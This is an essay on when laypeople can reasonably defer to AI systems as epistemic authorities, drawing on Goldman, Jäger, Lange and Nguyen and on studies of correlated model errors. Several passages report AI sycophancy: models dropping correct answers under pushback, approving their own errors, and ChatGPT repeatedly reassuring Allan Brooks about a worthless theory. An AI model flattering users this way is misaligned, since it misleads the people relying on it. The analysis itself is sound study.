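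Instruments fit into this network as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who could not explain a microscope can trust the people who designed it. Koskinen argues that many AI systems do not fit into it because they have what Humphreys called *essential* epistemic opacity. A process is essentially opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know everything about the process that matters to its result. The biologist could learn optics, but no human, including the developers, can follow all the computations in a large machine-learning system. So nobody can take full, informed responsibility for the results, and scientists who use them depend on something they cannot trust in Koskinen's sense.

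Koskinen's example is a printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. To a person, it looks like a small jumble of psychedelic colours. When it appears in a photograph, the program labels the image a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. Koskinen observes that a scientist would probably notice if a program labelled a seagull a toaster, but might miss an equally serious mistake that was less obvious.

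Juan Durán and Nico Formanek think scientists can justifiably rely on opaque simulations if they test them thoroughly, check that the results are robust and look at past successes and failures. Koskinen agrees that scientists do this, but objects that it establishes reliability and leaves out trust, so it does not explain how scientists can build on one another's work.

Another possible reply is that human minds are opaque too, since nobody can inspect the processes behind a colleague's memory, or even their own. Koskinen answers that science does not accept a claim merely because it came from somebody's mind. Historians, for instance, treat recollections with suspicion. A scientist has to produce a public justification that others can examine, and for a claim that comes from an opaque system there may be none. She does not object to scientists using such a system to come up with a hypothesis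 and then justifying it by other means.

Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty*, a reply to Koskinen, that trust in AI-based science does not require full transparency. The history of aspirin gives this some support. Doctors recommended aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They could still take responsibility for recommending it because they knew a good deal about its effects. People can answer for a result without understanding the process behind it if they have tested that process in the way they use it.

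Koskinen's argument therefore seems too strong for a program that reads one type of scan and has gone through trials on that type. The argument has more force against a general chatbot, because users keep asking chatbots questions that nobody has tested them on. The patient at home also has less protection than Koskinen's scientists, who have colleagues looking for mistakes.

### Whether reliability is enough for authority

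An *epistemic authority* is a source much better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) defines this more exactly. A is a recognised authority for S in a domain, at a time and for a goal such as gaining knowledge, if S correctly believes that A is able and prepared to help S reach that goal, and if A has this ability because A is in a substantially better position than S.

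Authority in this sense depends on who is asking. A source that is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A grandmother can be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe without being an expert, and an expert who cannot help outsiders is not an authority for them. A source can also lose its authority, as when a doctor who used to give sensible advice starts recommending 4,000 pills a day.

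Jäger's definition does not require S to have good reasons for believing in A. If a patient believes in a chatbot because it writes well, the chatbot is still an authority for that patient if it happens to be far more reliable than the patient and otherwise fits the definition. Jäger separately discusses how people can identify authorities.

Philosophers dispute whether a chatbot can be an authority at all. Jäger allows that people speak of theories and instruments as having authority, but thinks the authority of persons is arguably more basic, since persons made them. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that some AI systems are authorities, which he calls *artificial epistemic authorities*. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, sets out Hauswald's reasoning before attacking it. On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more than a novice does.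 Language models have no beliefs, so on this view they know and understand nothing and cannot be authorities. Yet their users relate to them in much the same way as novices relate to experts.

Hauswald considers three solutions. One could deny that language models are authorities, grant that they have mental states after all, or change the standard view, which is the option he chooses. He proposes that deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of truth strong enough for the user to adopt the attitude they suggest. The outputs are suitable signs if they are reliably related to the truth.

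Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees, and points to systems that already outperform people at some specialised tasks. Lange also turns the objection around, arguing that theories of authority that require beliefs must be mistaken because it seems so clear that AI systems already serve as authorities. This argument will persuade only readers who also find that clear. Hauswald's account has a drawback too. A thermometer's readings are also reliable signs of truth, so on his account an artificial authority looks much like a very versatile instrument. That may be all a user needs, but the word "authority" then no longer implies what people expect from a doctor, such as a sense of when to ask another question.

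Mizrahi gives two arguments against Hauswald. The first is that if language models are "bullshit machines", they do not deserve the respect due to an authority. Philosophers take this use of "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who meant speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. The second is that language models cannot take responsibility or be accountable for their outputs.

Hauswald replied in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective with *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* The question is a good one, because indifference to truth doesn't always make a source unreliable. A person who doesn't care about the truth will usually hit it only by accident, but a station departure board is usually right even though it can't care about the truth. Language models fall somewhere between the two, because developers reward them partly for correct results and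 partly for pleasing human raters. Their indifference to truth doesn't determine how reliable they are on a given kind of question, so only testing can settle that.

The argument from accountability is more damaging to the case for treating a chatbot as an authority, at least for a layperson. Patients have few grounds for trusting a pharmacist, and one of them is that the pharmacist could lose their licence. A chatbot has no licence to lose, so patients have one less reason to trust its answers, even if those answers are true.

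Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that accuracy cannot make an AI system an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, and AI systems have neither. They work in virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities and character. But when a person successfully makes a system part of their own thinking, the two can form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. They conclude that people should place their trust in the hybrid.

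Understanding matters in unusual cases, because someone who understands how a drug works is more likely to see that an ordinary rule does not apply. This is a reason to doubt the objection that a patient wants only a true answer and has no use for the chatbot's understanding. On the hybrid view, a pharmacist who uses a chatbot to search for drug interactions, and knows enough to reject a bad result, might form a hybrid expert with it. The patient and the chatbot probably do not, since neither can tell when the other has left something out.

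### Replacing one's own reasons

Suppose an AI system is reliable enough to be an authority for the patient, whether or not it has an inner life. The patient must still decide what to do with their own opinion. Linda Zagzebski, who adapted an idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, holds that they should set it aside. Under her principle of *preemption*, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to hold the same belief, and that reason replaces the person's other reasons for or against it. The patient may go on thinking about those other reasons but should no longer base the belief on them.

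The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which also goes back to Raz. An authority makes fewer mistakes than S does. If S always follows the authority, S's error rate falls to the authority's, and if S does anything else, S's error rate stays higher.

Suppose an authority and a layperson answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The authority gets 90 right and the layperson 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will be right on 54 questions and both wrong on 4. They will disagree on the other 42, where the authority will be right 36 times and the layperson 6 times. A layperson who always follows the authority gets 90 right. One who gives both opinions equal weight, by following the authority in a random half of the disagreements, gets 54 + 18 + 3 = 75 right, which is 15 fewer.

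The example counts against weighing reasons badly. Someone who knew both success rates would side with the authority in every disagreement and would also get 90 right. That person would also know when to be more or less confident. When the two agree, their answer is right 54 times out of 58, or about 93% of the time. When they disagree, the authority is right 36 times out of 42, or about 86%. A layperson who discards their own opinion has to be 90% confident in both cases. Katherine Dormandy makes the general point in terms of probability, saying that an authority's word together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's word alone.

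A layperson can do better than the authority by overruling it only on questions where the layperson knows a decisive fact that the authority lacks. Suppose there are five such questions and the authority gets three of them wrong. Overruling it on those five raises the score from 90 to 93, but it is hard for the layperson to know which five they are.

Jäger illustrates this with a story that the philosopher Bocheński told about learning to fly. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculation he chose an altitude of 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, dismissed the plan and told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, without giving a reason. Bocheński did as he was told. The instructor was probably right, but Bocheński could not tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations and rejected them or had never thought about them.

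Defenders of preemption have an answer for some cases of this kind. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann imagine an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear night and sees no comet. The layperson can now judge the claim as well as the astronomer can, so it has become exoteric in Goldman's terms. Constantin and Grundmann say it no longer belongs to the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that if the layperson did see the comet, the astronomer would lose authority over the claim by being right about it, which is absurd.

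Some critics think preemption is never appropriate. Jäger, a more moderate critic, allows that it may be the right response for a layperson who is "completely clueless" and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

### Lange's objections and the total evidence view

Lange rejects preemption for AI because he thinks three familiar objections to it become stronger in that case, although preemption looks even more attractive when the authority is a machine. He mentions that some specialised systems do not get tired, give more consistent results than people and improve faster. He adds that they work without social or economic pressure. That is true of the software, but the companies that build it do face commercial pressure because they have products to sell.

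One worry about treating AI as an authority is that users will defer to it uncritically. A layperson may have a relevant reason that an authority has missed. Lange expects users to overlook this more often with AI, because a system with an impressive record and hidden workings can seem infallible. They will assume that it has already considered their reasons. This worry is partly out of date for chatbots, because users can see what they have typed, but that helps only users who think about what they left out.

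Another problem is entrenchment. Lackey objected that people who grow up among extremists will choose extremists as their authorities, and that under preemption they may not then use their own doubts. Jäger answers that the extremists are not authorities, because they are not in a better position to know, though he concedes that this does not help someone who has picked the wrong ones. Lange argues that AI makes escape harder because algorithms can shape what users see without their noticing, and because AI systems do not show the hesitation or self-doubt that might alert people to a mistake. Today's chatbots do hedge, but *Wrong with Confidence* found that their hedges carry little information.

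Lange's remaining objection is that preemption cuts people off from the reasons for their beliefs. A doctor who defers to a diagnostic program gives up their own medical reasoning and, if the program returns only a verdict, gets no other reasoning to replace it. This objection applies better to an image classifier than to a chatbot, which will give reasons for almost anything. Those reasons help a doctor who can judge them, but a patient who can't may be no better off with four paragraphs of pharmacology than with a one-word answer.

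Lange's alternative is a *total evidence view*. The output of an artificial authority should count as one strong reason among the user's others and should not replace them. In practice users defer to a recognised authority by default, and withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

1. **Domain mismatch.** The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
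2. **Signs of unreliability.** There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. **A conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. **Evidence the system lacked.** The user has an independent reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange says this arrangement keeps professionals in practice, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. It also gives a reason for human oversight that does not depend on moral or political values, because people can catch errors that the system misses. It explains why distrust of AI can be rational, since users have no reason to defer to a system that has not proved reliable.

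The rule is less of a compromise than it sounds. Lange defines the view in terms of weighing reasons, but a user who follows the rule either defers or does not. When none of the four situations arises, that user behaves almost exactly as Zagzebski recommends. In the example of the 100 questions, the user would score 90, and would score more only by recognising the five questions on which the authority lacked a decisive fact. The rule's simplicity is probably an advantage, because most people would find it hard to attach a numerical weight to a chatbot's opinion.

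Lange also limits the default to systems that have shown sustained accuracy in their domain, allow continuing checks on their reliability, and give users some means of noticing when one of the exceptions applies. He thinks few current systems qualify. The closest are narrow medical imaging programs that have gone through rigorous clinical validation and let clinicians question an odd result.

### A user with no reasons to weigh

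If the patient has no opinion about the supplement and no evidence either way, the chatbot's answer has nothing to replace or add to. Preemption and the total evidence view then give the same result, and Lange grants that preemption is especially compelling for a layperson in this position. The patient can still use the total evidence view's list of exceptions, though some are easier to use than others.

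The patient can notice that another authority disagrees with the chatbot without understanding why. If a pharmacist says no where the chatbot said yes, that is enough reason to stop and reconsider. This exception doesn't help a patient who cannot reach anyone, and the patient needs some idea of whether the other source is about as reliable as the chatbot.

It is easy to tell when a question is outside the domain of a program that reads chest X-rays, because the program does only one thing. A general chatbot answers questions about drugs and boilers in the same window and tone, so the patient cannot tell which subjects it has been tested on. The patient will also miss most signs that the chatbot is unreliable. A patient who cannot recognise wrong answers about blood thinners would have to hear about repeated errors from someone with the knowledge to spot them.

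The exception for missing evidence looks more promising, because patients know more than anyone else about their own medicines and habits. Lange suggests that a user with a new fact can give it to the system and ask for an updated assessment. But the patient has to realise that the fact matters. Someone who didn't think to mention a third medicine because it seemed unrelated to blood will probably overlook it again when looking for exceptions.

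The four exceptions apply only to systems that people already have reason to defer to. On Lange's view, a patient has no reason to defer to a chatbot that nobody has shown to be reliable on similar questions, even if the patient finds that none of the exceptions applies.

The *principle of epistemic heed* requires more effort from the user. It belongs to a debate about superintelligence, imagined AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Nick Bostrom considered the principle that people should defer to such a system whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman worry that people who hand their decisions to AI, even fair and accurate AI, will lose practical wisdom, which they can keep only by using it. Under the principle of epistemic heed, which is meant to satisfy both sides, people should exercise their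 own reason as much as possible while paying careful attention to the system's opinion. They would form a judgement, try to understand the system's answer and the grounds for it, compare the two, and lean towards the system's answer where it is clearly better placed to judge.

If the system is always better placed, this procedure mostly leads to the same answers as deferring and takes longer. Supporters of the principle accept the delay, pointing out that people still walk and run when a car would be quicker, because the exercise is good for them.

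A patient who knows no pharmacology would get little practice from comparing judgements, because they have none of their own to compare. Ernest Sosa distinguishes two sorts of question. Many medical, legal and financial questions call only for information, and there is nothing wrong with taking that from someone else. Deeper choices call for reasoning of one's own. The patient needs information to learn whether the supplement interacts with the blood thinner, so for that question they mainly need a source that deserves deference. They still have to decide for themselves whether the supplement is worth the risk, and they do have reasons to weigh in making that decision.

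## How a non-expert can judge a source

To find a source that deserves deference, the patient has to judge people and machines that can answer questions about drugs better than the patient can. Plato doubted that anyone could do this. In the *Charmides*, Socrates imagines a man who is good at telling knowledge from ignorance but has never studied medicine, and asks whether he could tell a real doctor from a pretender. The man would have to question the candidate about health and disease, the subjects doctors know, and judge whether the answers were true and the treatments right. That takes medical knowledge, so it seems that only a doctor could recognize a pretender.

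Goldman looks for a way around this argument by comparing the novice to a juror who did not see a crime and has to choose between two eyewitnesses. The juror cannot compare their stories with the event, but can find out whether each witness was really there and how good their eyesight is. Similarly, a novice might collect evidence about the experts without judging their subject. Goldman lists five kinds: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, interests and biases, and track records. He was writing about human experts, and some of this evidence is much less useful when the source is a chatbot.

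### Arguments and how experts deliver them

Suppose pharmacists A and B argue about the supplement in front of the patient. The patient would struggle to judge directly whether A's premises are true and support A's conclusion, because most of the premises require specialist knowledge and B disputes them. Goldman thinks the patient can still learn something indirectly. If A rebuts every point B makes, and B never rebuts A, the best explanation may be that A knows more.

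Goldman adds, with less confidence, that quick and smooth replies may show that an expert has met an objection before and worked out an answer. Skilled debaters and coached witnesses can give the same impression. Scott Brewer, whom Goldman cites, warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where a convincing manner pays well, as in courts where each side hires its own experts.

When a person answers smoothly, that is some evidence that they know the subject, because most people stumble outside the subjects they know. A language model writes equally smooth prose whether or not it has learned the answer, and its speed depends mostly on the hardware and on how long the developer lets it work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 737 questions that needed a written answer. They scored how directly each answer addressed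 the question and, separately, how well it matched an expert's reference answer. Models that scored higher on directness tended to score lower on correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46). Fifteen models are too few to establish that directness is a bad sign, but the result doesn't support treating directness as evidence that an answer is correct.

Looking for unanswered rebuttals also does little to help a user judge a chatbot. If the user pastes one chatbot's answer into another, asks for objections and carries them back, neither chatbot is likely to run out of replies. An explanation may help the user test a particular answer, but a chatbot's ability to produce one is weak evidence that it is a good source.

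### When agreement adds evidence

If a second pharmacist agrees with the first, the patient will usually feel more confident, and often should. Goldman gives two cases in which agreement adds no evidence. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. If four people heard a rumour from the same place, it is no more credible when all four repeat it than when one does.

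He explains these cases with Bayes' rule, which tells people how to change their odds on a claim when they get new evidence. Write H for the claim, X(H) for one source's believing it and Y(H) for another's. When someone learns that X believes H, they should multiply their odds by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)

This is the chance that X would believe H if it were true, divided by the chance that X would believe it if it were false. When they learn that both sources believe H, they should multiply their original odds by

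P(X(H) and Y(H) | H) / P(X(H) and Y(H) | not H)

The rules of probability allow this to be split in two:

[P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not H)] × [P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is what X had already contributed. The right-hand bracket is what Y adds, and it compares how often Y backs X when X is right with how often Y backs X when X is wrong. For a follower who always backs the guru, both chances are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and the odds do not move. The bracket is also 1 if Y backs X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a source a *non-discriminating reflector*. It can be highly reliable and still add nothing, since anyone who copies a reliable guru is as reliable as the guru.

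In the supplement case, suppose the patient starts with even odds that the capsule is safe, and the chatbot is right 90% of the time whether the capsule is safe or not. If the chatbot answers that the capsule is safe, the odds rise to 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. If an equally accurate, independent source gives the same answer, the odds rise by another factor of 9, to 81 to 1, or almost 99% confidence.

Suppose that the second source agrees with 95% of the chatbot's right answers and repeats 60% of its errors. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the chatbot is right by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. That raises the odds to only about 14 to 1, and the patient's confidence from 90% to 93%. This source is itself right on about 90% of questions, so the patient could not tell it from the independent one by its accuracy.

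Its disagreement is much more informative. If it disagrees, the odds that the chatbot is right fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, nearly as low as if the independent source had disagreed. But it would contradict the chatbot on only 40% of the chatbot's errors, while the independent source would contradict it on 90%.

Goldman describes two ways in which human experts can be at least partly independent of each other. An expert may reach the same conclusion by a separate route, such as another experiment, or may listen to a colleague's reasons, think of objections the colleague never considered, and find that the objections fail. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume independence unless there is evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. He also thinks that a large majority can be weaker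 evidence than a small minority if the members of the minority are more reliable and depend less on one another. He would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

### Asking a second model

Developers train their models on much of the same text and by similar methods, so Goldman's reply to Pollock applies at least as strongly to chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using two public leaderboards. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.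 One Google model and one from the company Writer picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models missed, whereas the 60% in the worked example is the share of all one model's errors that the other repeats. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports results that can be used to estimate that share. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were asked to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. They were right 91–93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. With those figures, a second model would repeat about 60% of the first one's errors and agree with about 96% of its right answers, almost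 exactly as in the worked example. Judging responses is a different task from answering questions about drugs, so this is only a guide to the likely size of the effect.

A different brand name is therefore a poor guide to whether two models make errors independently. In the same experiments, frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with one another. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) predicted that an auditor from another model family would share fewer errors with the system it was checking, but found that it did not. Model capability seems to matter more. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and much smaller ones, which were right about two thirds of the time. Those figures imply that a small model's agreement would multiply the odds that a frontier model's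 answer is right by about 1.5, nearly as much as another frontier model's agreement would. But the small model's disagreement would be much weaker evidence of an error, because it is so often wrong when the frontier model is right.

People's errors appear to overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These were older models, and some of the overlap may come from events that surprised all of them. The comparison is still useful because people face surprises too.

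Agreement between models is excellent evidence on some questions and weaker evidence on others. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers solve problems separately. All four agreed on 85% of 500 competition maths problems, and 99.5% of those unanimous answers were right. On graduate-level science questions, only 77% of their unanimous answers were right, though this was still far better than the 37% scored by the panel's most common answer across all the science questions. Liu found that in the unanimous mistakes, the models had applied the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the unit that textbooks usually use.

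Agreement between two AI models is stronger evidence on a long calculation than on a yes-or-no question, because a calculation can have many wrong answers. Two models that both make mistakes will usually get different numbers, so a match suggests that both are right. A question such as "Is this supplement safe with my medication?" has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong must agree. The patient would learn more by asking each model what the supplement does to the drug and at what dose it matters, then comparing the details, although both models may still repeat the same outdated figure.

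Adding more models does not necessarily solve the problem. On 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. To do better than the vote, a user would have to know which model was best.

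Someone who sees only how well AI models agree with one another may overestimate their accuracy. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models diagnose what was going wrong for pupils in 100 extracts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.77 for agreement with one another, but only 0.52 to 0.60 for agreement with the human experts' consensus.

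The same reasoning applies to people who use chatbots. A friend who just repeats a chatbot's answer that the supplement is fine adds no evidence, like one of the guru's followers. A pharmacist who checks a drug reference does add evidence, because she reached her answer by a separate route. A pharmacist who reads the chatbot's reply and looks for omissions is also independent, in the second sense Goldman describes.

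### Asking the same model again

Many users who doubt an answer ask the same chatbot again. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much repetition helps with rough numerical estimates, where errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Averaging thirty answers from one model cut its error by a median of 1.7%. If the model had not tended to err in the same direction each time, the cut would have been 74–79%. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. Letting copies of a model debate for three rounds reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but hardly improved their accuracy. A user watching such a debate might mistake the growing agreement for progress.

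Asking a model to check its own answer can tell you little about whether the answer is right. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about medical images, then asked each model in a fresh context whether its answer was correct. The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Even if they had accepted every right answer, a "yes" would have multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.4 (1/0.71). All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. When the researchers hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible mistake 79% of the time.

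The models in these two studies were fairly small, and larger ones may check themselves better. But large models vary a great deal in how they respond to questioning. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled tests of how eleven frontier models react to pushback from a user. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. So if a chatbot changes its answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", the user cannot tell from the change alone whether the new answer is correct.

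Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, relied on this kind of check for three weeks in May 2025. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman told his story that August in the *New York Times* article *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral*. Brooks had asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The conversation turned to his own ideas about numbers, which the chatbot praised as a new kind of mathematics. It told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages, so he wrote to government agencies to warn them.

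Brooks tried to check the work by asking the chatbot more than fifty times whether it was real, and each time it reassured him. But the chatbot was about as likely to reassure him if the theory was worthless as if it was sound. In Goldman's terms, it was reflecting its own earlier answers, so the later reassurances added almost nothing, whereas fifty independent confirmations would have been overwhelming evidence.

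Brooks finally described the theory to Google's Gemini, whose answer put the chance of its being true close to zero. This is consistent with the studies that suggest a second model is a limited check, because the useful result was a disagreement. Starting a new conversation probably mattered as much as switching to another company's model. When Hill and Freedman had Gemini and Claude continue Brooks's existing conversation, both gave encouraging replies much like ChatGPT's. A new chat can remove an error that has built up over a long exchange, though errors the models learned in training will remain.

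### Credentials and appraisals

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify trainees who have learned the methods and facts that the examiners accept. American courts have similarly relied on experts' opinions of other experts. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test allowed scientific testimony only if its basis was generally accepted in its field, and judges still consider general acceptance among other criteria.

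A credential is useful because a person who passes an exam can usually do related things the exam did not cover. A pharmacist who can name the interactions of a blood thinner can probably also question a patient about their other medicines. It is much riskier to assume this of a language model. In the Colombian tests, the best model chose the right option on 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions, but no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness on the written ones. The two scores are not directly comparable, because only written answers could earn partial credit. Even so, a person who saw only the multiple-choice result would probably expect much better written answers than the models gave.

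The multiple-choice test ranked the models in almost the same order as the written questions did (a rank correlation of 0.94). Goldman's novice could therefore use it to decide whom to trust more. But the patient with one chatbot and one capsule needs to know whether the chatbot is good enough, which a ranking can't show.

Judging an expert takes competence, and the judge of a chatbot is often another language model. Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges of other models' answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it counted a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. A high mark from an AI judge may therefore reflect an error that both models share. Manrique and colleagues used a better method, in which legal experts graded some of the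 answers without knowing which model had written them, and the AI judge was checked against those grades.

### Interests and biases

A novice can often find out what an expert stands to gain, even without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may prefer to fund research on drugs that already look promising. But a reader who knows that a drug company paid for a report can give it less weight if it is favourable and more if it is unfavourable.

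Discounting works here because the reader knows which way the sponsor is biased. A chatbot's developer gains when users like its answers, and the human raters whose preferences shape its training tend to favour agreement. The chatbot's bias therefore depends on what each user seems to want. A patient who writes "It's fine to take this, isn't it?" should give a yes less weight than a no, while one who sounds frightened of the supplement may have to do the opposite. A bias that comes from one's own hopes is hard to correct for, as in Brooks's case.

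Goldman worried more about biases that affect a whole field. If every researcher in a field overstates its results to win funding, a novice who compares them will find nothing wrong. Developers generally train models on human approval, so a user who compares chatbots may get the same flattery from each and mistake it for consensus.

### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, because many statements that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. For example, hardly anyone can say in advance which repair will fix a broken air conditioner, but everybody in the room can tell afterwards whether it is running. Luck is an implausible explanation for a correct answer when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks a medicine that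 works from the tens of thousands available. Once a novice has verified a few experts in this way, those experts can vouch for others, and people they have trained probably share some of their ability.

Forecasting gives AI systems a public record that non-experts can judge, because anyone can check whether an event happened. Metaculus runs forecasting contests for people and machines. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places that September in the Metaculus Cup, which no AI had won before. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) puts the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question from May to August, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points.

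A novice can reasonably conclude from this record that the best forecasting bots are about as good as professional forecasters. The record is much weaker evidence about the chatbot on the patient's phone, because people built and tuned those bots for forecasting, and skill at estimating whether an event will happen by August may not carry over to drug interactions. Rapid change also makes a track record harder to rely on. A pharmacist with a good ten-year record is still the same person, but a developer may replace a model within months, and users then have to decide how far the old model's record applies to the new one.

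Only experts can grade most professional work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a user choosing between them by the index would have expected them to do about equally well.

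Epoch's tasks come from one organisation in one line of work, and a hospital might find a different gap or none. A layperson also has to take Epoch's word for the grades, so they are relying on Epoch's appraisal of a track record they can't check themselves. But the grades are better evidence than a benchmark for someone who wants similar work done, because the graders looked at the kind of output that person would receive.

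Users can also keep their own record of a chatbot's answers, but it takes many checks to reveal a small error rate. A source that is wrong once in twenty answers has a 36% chance of getting through twenty checks without a mistake. The answers that users can check are also unrepresentative. A person who has confirmed a chatbot's advice on recipes, spreadsheets and a noisy boiler has seen it succeed where failure would have been obvious, but a wrong answer to the supplement question would not be obvious. Goldman concedes that a novice will only occasionally be able to learn the relevant record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the expert witnesses.

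### Cognitive islands

Track records help only where a non-expert can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls such domains *obvious*. Anyone can test whether someone is an expert axe-thrower by handing them an axe and pointing at a distant target. In *subtle* domains, only experts can tell good results from bad, but a subtle domain may still be linked to an obvious one. Few people can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. A subtle domain with no such link is a *cognitive island*, where the *Charmides* argument that only an expert can tell who is an expert would be correct.

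Medicine is not an island, because it has tests that outsiders can understand, but a patient alone with a phone on a Sunday night may be unable to use any of them. Nguyen suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for a domain whose tests are so difficult or obscure that it works much like an island for a time. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash, but the term also fits the patient's situation.

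Brooks could also have tested the theory without judging the mathematics himself. Nguyen lists number theory as a plausible subtle domain, and says that to his own untrained eye a good proof looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. But encryption depends on number theory, and outsiders can understand a test of whether a method breaks encryption. Brooks could have tried using the theory, outside the chat, to open a locked file for which he did not have the key.

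The most likely cognitive islands, subjects in which only experts can recognise other experts, are morality and aesthetics, and perhaps philosophy. Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that the "credentials problem" makes moral advice useless, because people need moral judgement to recognise good advice, and anyone with that judgement doesn't need the advice. If his argument is right, it applies to every cognitive island.

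Nguyen replies that it treats everyone as either a complete novice or a complete expert. Most people who ask for moral advice are partly competent, and even experts consult one another. He gives several examples:

- A friend usually reaches the same moral conclusions as you do, but much faster. When you have to decide today, you can reasonably go with the friend's view.
- You know that you misjudge what is racially offensive. A friend shows good judgement on the moral questions that you can assess, which is a reason to trust that friend on the ones you can't.
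- An adviser keeps producing arguments against your views that you come to see are better than your own. That is a reason to think the adviser more expert than you.

The last example answers the further objection that people on an island can judge others only by how far those others agree with them, and so could never recognise anyone as better than themselves. Nguyen's reply shows that total pessimism is wrong, but he accepts Cholbi's point that complete novices cannot identify experts on an island.

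Even partial competence can be dangerous on a cognitive island, a subject where people have only their own judgement to tell them who is an expert. If that judgement is bad, they will choose bad advisers, who will make it worse. An enraged racist, for example, will pick more fanatical racists as moral guides. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. People can fall into one without being lazy or hearing a dishonest broadcaster, even if they carefully check their views with those they most respect. In a subject with practical tests, they would sooner or later see a repair fail or a bridge collapse.

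A chatbot makes some of Nguyen's signs of expertise less reliable. One of his examples is a friend who shares your moral intuitions and explains them far better than you can, which suggests that the friend understands them more deeply. A chatbot can do the same for almost any set of intuitions, including terrible ones, so its ability to explain a user's view well is weak evidence that the view is right. A user who treats it as strong evidence meets Nguyen's conditions for a runaway echo chamber without consulting anyone else.

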